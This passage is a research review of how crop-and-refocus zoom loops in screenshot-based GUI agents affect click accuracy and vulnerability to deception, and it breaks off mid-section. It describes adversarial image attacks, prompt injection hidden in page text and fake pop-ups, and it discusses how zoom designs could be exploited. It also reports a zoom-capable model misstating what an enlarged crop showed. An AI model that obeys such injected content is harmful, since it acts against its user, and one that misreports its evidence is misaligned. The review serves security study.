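# How inference-time crop and refocus loops change what a GUI agent can be fooled by

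## What does a GUI agent see, and how can it be deceived?

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface by looking at screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. A user might ask one to book a train, fill in an expense form or change a setting in a drawing program. Early agents mostly read the structured text underneath a page, such as its HTML, while newer ones work from screenshots (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, *Zoom in, Click out*, 2025).

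A picture of a whole screen is large, and the part that matters is often tiny, so many agents look more than once. They start with an overview of the whole screen, often shrunken, then cut out a region, enlarge it and examine this crop before they click. This crop and refocus loop runs at inference time, while the agent is at work, and doesn't require retraining the model. It generally makes clicks more accurate, but its effect on how easily someone can deceive the agent is much less clear. Researchers have attacked agents that look once and measured the accuracy of agents that look several times, but nobody seems to have published an end-to-end attack on a crop and refocus loop, so most of the answer has to come from related results.

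### One step, from screenshot to click

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a page of developer documentation for its Claude models, describes a typical cycle. A developer's program sends the model the user's request, the model requests a screenshot, and the program returns one. The model then responds with an action, such as a left click at the point (512, 742). The program carries out the click and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model answers without requesting anything further. Google's *Computer use* guide describes much the same exchange. The model has no direct access to the computer, so an agent that works purely from screenshots can learn about the page, including whether its last click had the intended effect, only from images.

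The delicate part of the step is grounding, which means finding the screen position of the element that an instruction refers to. Many grounding models write this position out as text, one digit at a time, and a program then reads the digits as numbers. Some models give a point and others a box, whose centre becomes the click. Researchers count the attempt as correct if the click lands inside the box around the intended element, but the computer carries out the click wherever it lands. Ran and Zhao (2026) point out in *MissClick* that the size of an error depends on which digit is wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1000 across the screen, an error of one in the last digit moves the click by a thousandth of the screen's width, while the same error in the hundreds digit moves it by a tenth. In one of their examples, a doctored screenshot shifts the click from a shop's quantity field to its checkout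 button.

If the program shrank the screenshot before sending it, it must scale the model's coordinates back up. When a screenshot 3840 pixels wide is shrunk to 2576, a one-pixel error in the model's answer becomes an error of about 1.5 pixels on the display.

### Patches, tokens and lost detail

The model inside the agent is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. It divides an image into small squares called patches and turns them into tokens, the units it also uses for words. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude uses one token for every block of 28 × 28 pixels, so an image takes ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉ tokens. A 1000 × 1000 pixel image takes 36 × 36, or 1,296, tokens. OpenAI uses squares of 32 × 32 pixels for many of its models.

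Every token takes computing time and money, and a fifty-step task can easily produce fifty screenshots. Providers therefore limit image size or let developers choose how much detail to pay for. Google's *Vision understanding* guide, for example, lists budgets from 70 to 1,120 tokens per image and describes the choice as a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Another reason to limit image size is that models trained on low-resolution images tend to do badly on very large ones, whatever the token budget.

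Shrinking a screenshot of a dense screen can erase small details. Older Claude models receive a 3840 × 2160 screenshot at 1456 × 819, so each remaining pixel stands for about seven original ones. Newer models receive it at 2576 × 1449, so each pixel stands for about two. The strokes of small type are only a pixel or two wide, and shrinking can blend them with the background between them. An 8 and a 3 can then look the same, as can two toolbar icons that differ in one detail. Enlarging the shrunken image does not restore the lost detail, so a useful crop has to come from the screen at native resolution, before any shrinking.

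In *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025) reduced screenshots to about 200,000 pixels and found that the accuracy of two open grounding models fell, from 82.33% to 44.85% for OS-Atlas and from 86.81% to 70.20% for UGround. A drop is what one would expect, but current commercial models shrink screenshots far less, so the size of this drop is little guide to how they would perform.

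Not every overview loses detail. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its "original" setting, keeps a screenshot's full dimensions up to 30,000 patches, and a 3840 × 2160 screen needs 8,160. For such an agent, cropping magnifies part of the screen but adds no pixels that the overview lacked. OpenAI still lists small text among the limitations of its vision models and advises developers to enlarge it.

The standard test of small targets is ScreenSpot-Pro, which Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) built because earlier benchmarks had made grounding too easy. The older ScreenSpot used screenshots cropped to a local area, where the target took up 2.01% of the image on average. For ScreenSpot-Pro, people with at least five years' experience of professional software recorded their full screens as they worked. The benchmark has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from 23 applications such as Photoshop,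 AutoCAD and MATLAB. The average target covers 0.07% of the screen, which is equivalent to about one of the 1,560 tokens that an older Claude model uses for a 3840 × 2160 screen.

At release, the best model, OS-Atlas-7B, hit 18.9% of the targets. It hit 28.1% of those with text on or beside them and 4.0% of the bare icons. By December 2025, Jiang and colleagues had reached 73.1% with a larger model and a zoom procedure. The benchmark tests only single clicks, not planning or sequences of actions. Its screenshots come from real working sessions, and nobody added anything to them to mislead a model.

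### Three kinds of deception

An attacker can use a picture that looks ordinary to a person to take control of a GUI agent. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) showed that slight changes to a picture's pixels can make a model output commands of the attacker's choosing when it receives a screenshot containing the picture. For example, an agent scrolling through a social media feed for its user might come across an altered holiday photograph and send the user's private data elsewhere. The attacker finds these changes by calculating how each pixel affects the model's output and adjusting the pixels accordingly. Researchers call a small change spread over many pixels an adversarial perturbation, and a visible, confined region computed to cause errors wherever it appears an adversarial patch. The pictures in *MIP against Agent* share features of both, because the change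 is confined to one region but hard to notice.

Plain text can also deceive an agent. A hotel review might end with a sentence telling AI assistants to reserve a different hotel. A human reader would ignore it, but the model receives the user's request, the developer's instructions and the contents of the screen as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence reliably marks which part has the authority to give orders. Prompt injection is text or imagery in the material an agent reads that the agent mistakes for an instruction from its user. Anthropic warns developers that instructions on webpages or in images may override the user's own.

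An attacker can also misrepresent what an interface does, without relying on the model to misread the screen or obey injected instructions. For example, an ordinary-looking pop-up on a recipe page might ask visitors to confirm that they are human, but its button leads to the attacker's site. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) uses six such pop-ups, posing as human checks, sign-in prompts and permission requests. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) has a language model write each pop-up to suit what the agent was doing in the three preceding steps. The agent may read every word correctly and still be wrong about what the button does. If the button's destination appears nowhere on the screen, a sharper image of the button will not reveal it.

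These categories overlap. Much of the literature counts fake pop-ups as prompt injection, and a pop-up can also carry a direct command. *AgentHijack* (2026) groups earlier attacks partly by their carrier (faint text, pop-ups, advertisements or image patches). For an agent that zooms, it is more useful to group attacks by what they depend on. Computed pixels depend on the exact values that reach the model, an injected sentence has to be legible, and a fake dialog box has to match its surroundings. Cropping and enlarging change the pixel values, the legibility of text and the visible surroundings, and there is no reason to expect the same effect on each kind of attack.

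### What the attacker can and cannot touch

Most of this research assumes an outside attacker who supplies some of what appears on the screen, such as a web page, an advertisement, a posted image or a document, but cannot alter the model or the user's instruction. *MIRAGE* (2026) sets stricter limits than most. Its attacker fills one region of an otherwise legitimate page and cannot alter the site's own components, the browser, or the agent's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), memory or tools.

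Some studies give the attacker much more control. Ran and Zhao let the attacker change every pixel of the screenshot, as do Zhao and colleagues. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) compares earlier attacks, including WebInject, which needs control of the whole rendered page, and VWA-Adv, which needs only a single image on it. Control of a whole page is realistic if the agent visits a site that the attacker owns, but an advertiser does not control the whole screen, including the taskbar and other windows. Results from full-screen attacks are best read as showing what the model is vulnerable to in principle.

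Attackers on a live screen face another obstacle because the agent's software usually resizes the screenshot, including the pixels they placed on the page, before the model receives it. Aichberger and colleagues had to include this resizing in their calculations so that the image would still work afterwards.

An attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as their space on the screen. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and can compute exactly how changing pixels changes the output. Ran and Zhao, Aichberger and colleagues, and *MIRAGE* all use white-box attacks, which is possible because they attack models whose weights are public. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights and can at most try inputs and watch what the agent does. An attacker doesn't need the weights to use a written instruction or a fake sign-in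 box. The companies behind the leading commercial agents keep their weights private, so white-box results are indirect evidence about those agents.

### Reading an attack success rate

Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, but they define that goal differently enough to mislead a careless reader. For attacks meant only to make a click miss, Zhao and colleagues report the proportion by which accuracy falls. OS-Atlas was right on 94.14% of text targets on mobile screens before the attack, and the attack success rate was 36.27%. The model therefore still hit about 60% of its targets under attack, and counting every miss would have given a success rate of about 40%. Ran and Zhao also count an answer with no valid coordinates as a success if the attack aimed to disrupt the click, and as a failure if it aimed to steer the click to a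 particular place. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, both buttons close the pop-up, but only a click on the accepting one counts as a successful attack.

A low success rate can also mean that the attack was weak. When Zhao and colleagues tried to steer UGround's clicks to a tiny area in the corner of full-resolution screenshots, they succeeded 9.85% of the time. Ran and Zhao aimed at other real elements on the page and gave more weight to the coordinate digits that move a click furthest. They succeeded 62.67% of the time against the same model, on tasks from the same benchmark. The comparison is rough because the targets were different, but the earlier figure greatly understated how vulnerable UGround is.

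### A second look

OpenAI's *Computer use* guide tells developers to treat page content as untrusted input. An agent that looks once receives one image of that content per step, and a crop and refocus loop adds more. A crop may show that the agent misread a label in the blurred overview, which lets it correct itself before it clicks. But the crop comes from the same screen, so whoever supplied the page or advertisement in it also supplied part of the evidence for the correction. Each extra look checks the first but is also new input that someone else may have shaped, so zooming in may expose some deceptions and make the agent vulnerable to others.

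## How do crop and refocus loops work?

A crop and refocus loop needs a way to choose where to crop next, how much to enlarge and when to stop, and a way to convert a position in the last crop into a position on the screen. ZoomClick, the procedure Jiang and colleagues used to reach 73.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, does this with a little arithmetic outside an unmodified grounding model. Every call to the model takes an image and an instruction and returns a point. The surrounding program determines which image to send next.

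### ZoomClick step by step

ZoomClick begins with an agreement test. It gives the model the same instruction five times, once with the whole screenshot and once with each quadrant. It converts the five answers into screen positions and finds the quadrant answer closest to the whole-screen answer. If the two are less than 50 pixels apart, the loop starts from the quadrant answer; otherwise, it starts from the whole-screen answer.

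A tile shows the target in more detail, which is a reason to prefer its answer, but usually only one of the four tiles contains the target. Grounding models tend to return a point whether or not the target is there, so most of the tile answers are useless. The program can find the good one with little computation by checking which tile answer agrees with the full view's. Jiang and colleagues also tried drawing all five points on the screenshot and asking the model to choose, but this worked less well. Qwen3-VL-32B, a general-purpose vision-language model, scored 65.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro when it made the choice and 72.1% when the program compared distances.

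The program then narrows the view around the current point. If the current view has width W and height H, the next crop measures

new width = max(ρ × W, m)

new height = max(ρ × H, m)

where the shrink ratio ρ is 0.5 and the minimum crop size m is 768 pixels. The minimum keeps some of the surroundings in view, such as neighbouring labels or the rest of a toolbar. It helps some models and not others. Without it, Qwen3-VL-32B dropped from 72.1% to 65.2%, while UI-Venus-7B, a smaller model trained specifically on interfaces, rose slightly from 63.9% to 65.5%.

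Each crop comes from the original screenshot rather than from the previous crop, so no detail is lost between steps. If a crop around a point near the edge of the screen would extend past that edge, the program either shifts the crop back inside or trims the excess. A third option, shrinking the crop until it fits around the point, cut Qwen3-VL-32B's score to 63.6%. Toolbars and sidebars sit at the edges of the screen, where shrinking the crop leaves the model with a tiny image of an icon and almost nothing around it.

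The model gives its answer as two fractions, x̂ and ŷ, which say how far across and how far down the crop the target lies. If the crop runs from (x₁, y₁) to (x₂, y₂) on the screen, the corresponding screen position is

x = x₁ + (x₂ − x₁) × x̂

y = y₁ + (y₂ − y₁) × ŷ

The loop stops after three answers, counting the one from the agreement test, or earlier if the crop has reached its minimum size. The last answer becomes the click. The paper's introduction also lists the model detecting no target as a reason to stop, but the pseudocode has no step for it. In the standard setting, one click can take seven calls to the model, five for the agreement test and two for the crops.

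The model keeps no memory from one call to the next. Jiang and colleagues tried passing information forward, but accuracy fell. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 54.1% without memory, 49.8% when told where it had last clicked, and 19.0% when shown the previous image and click together. They argue that the model had never learned to use such information and stuck to its earlier mistakes. A model trained to use it might well do better.

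### An example with numbers

Suppose a screen measures 3840 × 2160 pixels and the target is an icon 24 pixels square, centred at (2400, 700). The model's answers in this example are invented, but the arithmetic is ZoomClick's.

Given the whole screen, the model answers (0.635, 0.335), which is pixel (2438, 724), 26 pixels to the right of the icon's edge. Given the top-right tile, which runs from 1920 to 3840 across and from 0 to 1080 down, it answers (0.26, 0.66), which is pixel (2419, 713) on the full screen. The two answers are 22 pixels apart, so they pass the agreement test and the loop starts from the tile's answer, although a click there would still miss the icon by seven pixels.

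The first crop is half the screen's width and height, 1920 × 1080, around that point. It runs from 1459 to 3379 across and from 173 to 1253 down. The model answers (0.495, 0.48), so the position is

x = 1459 + 1920 × 0.495 ≈ 2409

y = 173 + 1080 × 0.48 ≈ 691

which is just inside the icon's top-right corner. Halving again would give a crop of 960 × 540, but the minimum raises the height to 768. The second crop therefore runs from 1929 to 2889 across and from 307 to 1075 down. The model answers (0.49, 0.51), which maps to (2399, 699), almost exactly the icon's centre. This is the third answer, so the program clicks there.

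The example also shows why cropping helps even when the model doesn't get better at aiming. Suppose its answers are always off by 1% of the width of the image it receives. That error is 38 pixels on the whole screen, 19 in the first crop and about 10 in the second. The icon's edge is 12 pixels from its centre, so only an answer from the second crop would land on it.

### How much zooming helps

UI-Venus-72B, which scored 73.1% with zooming, has a published ScreenSpot-Pro score of 61.9% without it, and Jiang and colleagues measured 61.4% in their own run. Zooming helped other models more, raising Qwen3-VL-32B from 54.0% to 72.1% and UI-Venus-7B from 50.3% to 65.7%. The 7B model with zooming therefore scored higher than the 72B model without it. UI-Venus-72B gained more on icons without text (36.8% to 51.5%) than on targets with text (76.6% to 86.4%), but it still missed almost half of the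 icons.

Most of the benefit comes from the first crop. Without the agreement test, a single crop took Qwen3-VL-32B from 54.0% to 67.2%, a second took it to 68.9%, and a third added only 0.2 points. The agreement test added about three more points.

The gains are smaller on UI-Vision, a benchmark built from 83 desktop applications, where UI-Venus-72B rose from 36.8% to 42.5%. The paper's text gives the starting point as 25.5%, which would make the improvement look three times as large, but its results table lists that score for a different model, UI-TARS-72B.

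Models have improved a good deal since ZoomClick, and zooming still helps them. *GUI-Lens* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scores 74.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro in a single look, already above ZoomClick's best, and 87.9% with the paper's cropping procedure. Claude Opus 4.7 goes from 57.4% to 82.3%. *What Happens Before Decoding?* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2026) got 80.1% from a smaller open model, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, by combining one simple zoom with a second reading of the image. *AdaGround* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reached 75.9% with Qwen3-VL-32B, the model on which ZoomClick scored 72.1%.

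Researchers don't fully agree on what zooming can repair. Lin and colleagues argue that running a model several times cannot correct errors from earlier runs. They looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to the next token. Before the model writes anything, its attention is spread over several candidate elements, and it collapses onto one region as soon as the first token appears. When the answer is wrong, the attention stays far from the target while the model writes the coordinates.

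The argument makes more sense as a claim about one kind of error than about all errors, because a single crop lifted Qwen3-VL-32B by 13 points and must have corrected many first answers. If the model has found the right toolbar but missed the icon by a few pixels, the next crop contains the icon and the model can try again. Someone trying to deceive an agent would instead aim to make it choose a similar-looking button elsewhere on the screen, because the next crop then shows that button in greater detail and may not contain the right one.

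### What starts a zoom and what sets the crop

ZoomClick zooms on every instruction, however easy, and always around the last answer. Other loops that leave the model's weights unchanged work differently. Two of the designs below come from *DiMo-GUI* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *UI-Zoomer* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which also describes RegionFocus. The entries for iterative narrowing and MVP follow Wang and colleagues' account.

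| Design | What starts a zoom | What sets the crop |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative narrowing | Every instruction | The last prediction |
| DiMo-GUI | Every instruction, until successive predictions land close together | The last prediction |
| RegionFocus | An error when the agent carries out an action | Candidate regions on the screen |
| UI-Zoomer | Disagreement or low confidence among sampled predictions | The spread of those predictions |
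| MVP | Every instruction | The model's attention, which produces several crops |

Iterative narrowing, from 2024, is the simplest of these loops. DiMo-GUI adds a stopping rule to the same idea. It halves the view around each prediction for up to seven rounds and stops early when a prediction moves by less than one-sixth of the previous image's diagonal. On a 3840 × 2160 screen, the diagonal is about 4,406 pixels, so in the first round two predictions can be 734 pixels apart and still end the search. A crowded toolbar could easily fit within that gap, which is nearly fifteen times the distance ZoomClick's agreement test allows.

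DiMo-GUI also searches twice, once for text and once for icons, because models often choose a related word when the target is an icon. It then gives the model both candidates and the full screen, and the model picks one. Wu and colleagues used this procedure to raise OS-Atlas-7B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 18.9% to 49.7%.

Zooming every time is slow and can reduce accuracy. When Tang and colleagues ran DiMo-GUI on ScreenSpot-v2, an easier benchmark with larger targets, accuracy fell from 81.84% to 77.20% and the run took about eleven times as long. Their own method, UI-Zoomer, therefore first checks the model's uncertainty. It randomly samples eight boxes from the model and calculates the average overlap between pairs, which is 0 if no boxes overlap and 1 if all are identical. It then adds the model's average confidence in the tokens it generated. If the sum is high enough (above 1.0 for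 UI-Venus-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro), UI-Zoomer accepts the box that most of the others support and does not zoom.

If the sum is too low, UI-Zoomer discards the two boxes furthest from the middle of the group and uses the other six to size a square crop:

side = 2 × γ × √(variance of the box centres + (box size / 4)²)

with γ at 2.5 and a minimum side of 512 pixels. The program works this out separately for width and height and uses the larger result. Suppose that the boxes are small and their centres scatter with a standard deviation of 300 pixels. The crop is then 1,500 pixels wide. With a standard deviation of 100 pixels the formula gives only 500, so the minimum applies. The model answers once more from this crop, and that answer becomes the click.

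RegionFocus has the agent look again only after an execution error. This saves computing time, but it misses mistakes that don't cause an error, as can happen when the agent clicks the wrong button.

MVP combines several views rather than following a single chain of crops. It cuts out the regions the model attends to most, gets a prediction from each and keeps the largest cluster of predictions. With Qwen3-VL-32B, it scored 74.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro, slightly above ZoomClick with the same model. Attention can also guide a chain of crops. *Zoom to Essence* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures attention just before the model writes each coordinate, then crops the window with the highest total attention. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which developers do not have when they use a commercial model over the internet.

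Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the underlying models differ, but several teams have used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scores about 27% on ScreenSpot-Pro unaided. RegionFocus brings it to 32.1%, UI-Zoomer to 41.0% and ZoomClick to 44.0%. Each team chose its own prompts and settings, so the difference between UI-Zoomer and ZoomClick may not mean much. GUI-Cursor, which trains the same model to use visual feedback, reached 56.5%.

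### Models that ask for a zoom

A fixed procedure controls the crops in all of these designs. Developers can instead give the model a zoom tool and train it to decide when and where to zoom. GUI-Eyes trains a model to do this on interfaces through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results.

A model that can zoom does not necessarily use what the crop shows. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with three versions of a 45-megapixel street scene, in which a woman holds up a smartphone, a calculator or a television remote. DeepEyes, an earlier model with a trained zoom tool, answered "smartphone" for all three. In the third version, it zoomed in on the whole remote and still reported that the enlarged image confirmed a smartphone. When the researchers showed it the same crop in a new conversation, it correctly identified the remote.

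Ordinary reinforcement learning does little to prevent this, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as a careful reading. Lin and colleagues changed the reward so that a model earns extra credit for an answer when it also gets the other versions of the picture right. On their benchmark, where the altered object typically covers 0.0075% of the photo, this modestly raised the share of sets in which the model answered every version correctly, from 59.3% to 63.3%. The benchmark uses photos rather than interfaces, but a GUI agent could plausibly make a similar mistake. If a button said "Cancel" where a page would normally say "Continue", the agent might zoom in on the label and still answer as if it said "Continue".

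### Claude's zoom action

Anthropic's computer use tool includes a zoom action, which is on unless the developer turns it off. Claude specifies a region by its top-left and bottom-right corners. The developer's program then captures that region at full resolution and returns it as a separate image, scaled to fit within the usual screenshot size.

Suppose a display is 3840 × 2160 and its screenshots reach Claude at 2576 × 1449. If Claude zooms in on the region from (1400, 400) to (1800, 625), that region covers 400 × 225 pixels in the screenshot but about 596 × 335 on the display, so the zoomed image can draw on more than twice as many pixels as the screenshot has for that region.

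Claude gives all its coordinates in the space of the full screenshot, even after a zoom. If it sees a button in the centre of the zoomed region, it has to click near (1600, 512) rather than at the centre of the zoomed image. In ZoomClick the program converts the coordinates with a formula, but here the model has to convert them. A zoom can therefore help Claude tell buttons apart without making its click more precise.

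Zooming is also up to the model. According to Anthropic, Claude zooms when it needs to read small text or inspect an element that is illegible in the ordinary screenshot, such as a file name in a sidebar. If Claude isn't zooming when developers expect it to, asking about a particular region or element instead of the whole screen can help. Even when the zoom action is available, Claude may not have zoomed in before a particular click.

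Another difference from ZoomClick is that the zoomed image is added to the conversation, which may still contain earlier screenshots. Claude can compare the close view with the wide one, but any text in the crop is also added to the conversation.

### Design choices that matter for security

The crop region determines what the agent can notice. On a 3840 × 2160 screen, ZoomClick's first crop extends 960 pixels to either side of the starting point and 540 above and below it, unless the point is near an edge. If the starting point lands on a fake button, the real one would still be in view if it were right next to the fake, but on the far side of the screen it could fall outside this crop, and later crops are even smaller.

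UI-Zoomer has a different weakness, because it does not zoom when eight confident predictions agree on the wrong button. When the model picks the region itself, as Claude does, text on the page might influence its choice. These risks follow from how the designs work, but that does not establish how easily an attacker could exploit them.

ZoomClick and UI-Zoomer cut their crops from a saved screenshot, so the overview and every crop show the screen at the same moment. Claude's zoom captures the display again, so it can reveal changes to the page since the first screenshot. A crop from a saved screenshot misses those changes, even though the click will land on the live page. Even when the page hasn't changed, scaling can cause the model to receive different pixel values for the same picture in the overview and in the crop.

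Few of these loops check the result. Wang and colleagues point out that ZoomClick and UI-Zoomer, among others, accept the answer from the zoomed view unconditionally, even if the crop has lost the context that identified the target. ZoomClick's agreement test comes before the zoom, and when the answers disagree, the loop continues from the whole-screen answer.

The 50-pixel threshold in that test also doesn't account for cases where both predictions are wrong. Jiang and colleagues derived it only from pairs of successive predictions in which at least one was right. The predictions lay 8 pixels apart on average when both were right and 207 pixels apart when only one was, and a cut-off near 50 distinguished the two groups 91.8% of the time. If a fake button is convincing, two successive predictions would probably agree very closely, and the test would count that agreement as a good sign. A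 vote among several crops, as in MVP, has much the same problem if the fake looks convincing in most of them.

The model also doesn't reliably decline an instruction when the target is missing. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3-VL on 54 instructions whose targets were not on the screen, and neither version declined any of them in a single pass. If a crop leaves out the real button, the model will probably click something else.

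## When does zooming mislead an agent without any attacker?

Crop and refocus loops turn some correct answers into wrong ones even on screens that nobody has tampered with. Anyone measuring an attack on such a loop has to know how often this happens, or they will blame the attack for mistakes the agent would have made anyway.

### How often zooming spoils a right answer

Jiang and colleagues built GUIZoom-Bench to test when zooming misleads an agent. They had UI-Venus-72B look at each ScreenSpot-Pro screenshot four times, first the whole screen and then three successively smaller crops, and recorded whether each answer was right. They sorted the screenshots by when the model first hit the target and whether it stayed right afterwards. The counts below are inferred from the percentages they report, which fit groups of these sizes.

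| Group | First hit | Afterwards | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-normal | Whole screen | Stays right | 928 |
| Easy-mislead | Whole screen | Goes wrong | 42 |
| Hard-normal | A crop | Stays right | 217 |
| Hard-mislead | A crop | Goes wrong | 37 |
| Hard-est | Never | | 357 |

UI-Venus-72B therefore hit 970 targets on its first look, and zooming made it miss 42 of them (about 4%) at some point. Zooming also let it find another 217 targets and keep them. Zooming is clearly worthwhile for this model, but an attack that made it miss 4% of its first-look hits would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary effects of zooming.

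Jiang and colleagues then tried other models on the same groups. These are the percentages of targets that three of them hit in the two mislead groups:

| Model | Group | Whole screen | First crop | Second crop | Third crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-7B | Easy-mislead | 31.0 | 38.1 | 40.5 | 42.9 |
| UI-Venus-7B | Hard-mislead | 18.9 | 35.1 | 35.1 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Easy-mislead | 23.8 | 35.7 | 45.2 | 47.6 |
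| Qwen3-VL-32B | Hard-mislead | 21.6 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 54.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Easy-mislead | 19.0 | 26.2 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Hard-mislead | 18.9 | 24.3 | 21.6 | 18.9 |

On the hard-mislead group, UI-Venus-7B's score rises sharply with the first crop and drops only with the last, from 35.1% to 29.7%, a difference of two screenshots out of 37. The paper describes this as a steady drop. Most of the open models gain from zooming even on the screens that misled UI-Venus-72B, so whether zooming misleads depends on the model as well as the screen.

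These screens are still harder than most. Qwen3-VL-32B ends at about 50% on the two mislead groups, while on easy-normal it rises from 56.1% to 92.0% with a single crop. That rise probably overstates the benefit of zooming, because the model's first-look figures average about 41% across all five groups, but its single-look score elsewhere in the same paper is 54.0%.

Zooming can mislead an agent in three ways. The crop can leave out the context that identifies the target, make a lookalike more prominent, or look unlike the model's training data.

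### Lost context

A settings window might have four identical "Edit" links, each belonging to the heading above it. If a crop shows a link without its heading, the model can't identify which link it is, however detailed the crop is.

Tang and colleagues attribute DiMo-GUI's drop in accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 to lost context. They argue that the model was already using the surroundings well on easy screens, and zooming removed them. This is plausible, but DiMo-GUI's separate searches for text and icons may also have contributed. Tang and colleagues instead zoom only when the model is uncertain, which raised UI-Venus-7B's accuracy on the same benchmark from 94.0% to 94.9%.

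Losing context is different from losing detail, and there is a good theory of when zooming avoids the latter. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, measure how well a model can see a target by the number of tokens it spans on each side:

S = m × s / t

The target's size in tokens is S = ms/t, where m is the side of the target in original pixels, s is the scale at which the image reaches the model, and t is the side of the pixel block that makes up one token. Take a 24-pixel icon in a 3840-pixel-wide screenshot that is scaled to 2576 pixels wide for Claude. The scale is 0.67 and each token is 28 pixels on a side, so S is about 0.57. In a crop at native resolution S is 0.86, and enlarging that crop 1.75 times raises it to 1.5, the value the paper recommends.

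Shi and colleagues prove that splitting an image into several views cannot lower the expected share of targets found, as long as no view shows the image at a smaller scale than the whole-image view did and neighbouring views overlap by at least the size of one object. The proof assumes that, on average, neither giving a target more tokens nor removing other content makes the target harder to find.

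They tested this with about 187,000 requests to 12 models. When a split reduced the scale, the models found fewer targets in 19 of 21 combinations of model and data. A program can reduce the scale by accident if it resizes every image to suit a fixed symbol size before cutting it up. On one small architectural drawing, this resizing cut S from 2.86 to 1.40, and GPT-5.4 went from finding every symbol to three-quarters of them. Overlap matters too, because cutting their images into four quadrants without overlap sliced through 9% to 19% of the targets. ZoomClick's quadrants don't overlap either, although it can fall back on its whole-screen answer.

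Their guarantee doesn't solve the problem with the "Edit" links. In their tests, the model had to find every copy of a given symbol and could recognise each one by its appearance alone, so removing other content was harmless. But when an instruction depends on a heading, a crop can meet both conditions and still leave out the heading the agent needs.

### Lookalikes

The instructions "Unpin the first mail entry" and "View oldest logs" were among those that misled ZoomClick. In both cases, several nearly identical elements sat close together, and the right one differed from its neighbours mainly in its position in the order. The model drifted towards whichever element was most prominent or central. Cropping could make this worse, because if a crop starts at the third email in the inbox, that email becomes the first one in view.

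Lookalikes can also waste an agent's time. In *The Perceptual Bandwidth Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) built FOVEA, a search planner for very large images. It takes the model's suggested crop, generates larger and smaller versions, and asks the model whether each contains enough information to answer the question. The most elaborate version of FOVEA also simulates the next step before choosing.

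When the task was to find the largest football field in an aerial image, the planner kept zooming in on smaller fields and ran out of steps before it reached the right one. Each zoom was reasonable, since the fields resembled the target and only a closer look could rule them out. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, so the case shows only that a search can fail this way.

A more common failure was that the target was invisible in the overview, so the planner never considered the right region. In a test on 50 aerial images with one starting suggestion each, this accounted for all 25 wrong answers. With nine starting suggestions, it accounted for seven, but accuracy rose only from 50% to 54%. In 13 of the 23 remaining failures, the model had a relevant crop but still answered wrongly.

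### Unfamiliar views

Two other cases that misled ZoomClick, "Update style" and "Overlap Constraint", don't fit either explanation. In both, the crop contained the target and plenty of its surroundings, but the model chose something else. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these cluttered, irregular views were too different from the model's training data. They based this on how the crops look and didn't compare the crops with the training data.

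There is better evidence that models are sensitive to harmless changes to a page's appearance. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) took 390 steps from recorded web tasks and rendered each saved page unchanged, at 70% browser zoom, with smaller text, and with new styling and reordered buttons. They gave three open seven-billion-parameter models the same instructions on the original and altered pages. Some instructions named the target directly, and others described it by a neighbour, as in "the button above 'Email'". Testing each model on both kinds of instruction, with and without written reasoning, gave 12 configurations and 4,680 pairs of answers for each kind of change.

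At 70% zoom, 485 right answers became wrong and 241 wrong answers became right. Overall, accuracy fell by about five percentage points, and the drop was significant in nine of the 12 configurations. With new styling, 378 right answers became wrong and 320 wrong answers became right, and accuracy fell significantly in only one configuration. In both cases, about 15% of the answers changed between right and wrong.

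That second figure matters for attack research. Researchers who alter a page and count every right answer that turns wrong as a success will blame the attack for hundreds of errors that a harmless redesign would also have caused. They need to compare the attack with a harmless change of similar size, and to count the wrong answers that turn right as well.

However, browser zoom at 70% keeps the whole page in view and draws each element with fewer pixels, while cropping shows only part of the page and gives each element more. *GUI-Perturbed* therefore doesn't measure how often cropping misleads an agent, and some of the loss at 70% may come from smaller targets.

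Still, both change the target's size and position. Wang, Sikka and colleagues saw models click on whatever now occupied the target's old position, and concluded that the models had partly memorised where things usually are. A crop would also make memorised positions wrong, for instance by moving a button from the corner of the screen to the middle of the image. On ScreenSpot-Pro the extra detail evidently outweighs this problem, but there is less to gain when targets are already large.

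The study also shows that these models use context poorly even when all of it is visible. On unaltered pages, UI-TARS-1.5 hit 91.0% of the targets that the instruction named directly, but only 35.0% of those it described in relation to a neighbouring element. GTA1, the best of the three models on the second kind of target, dropped from 92.8% to 65.8%. A crop that leaves out the neighbouring element would presumably lower accuracy further.

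### Wrong and empty crops

Sometimes an agent crops the wrong place altogether. This matters more if the model relies on the crop. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, another model with a trained zoom tool, did so. After each model had reasoned and zoomed, they replaced its crop with a different part of the picture and left its written reasoning unchanged.

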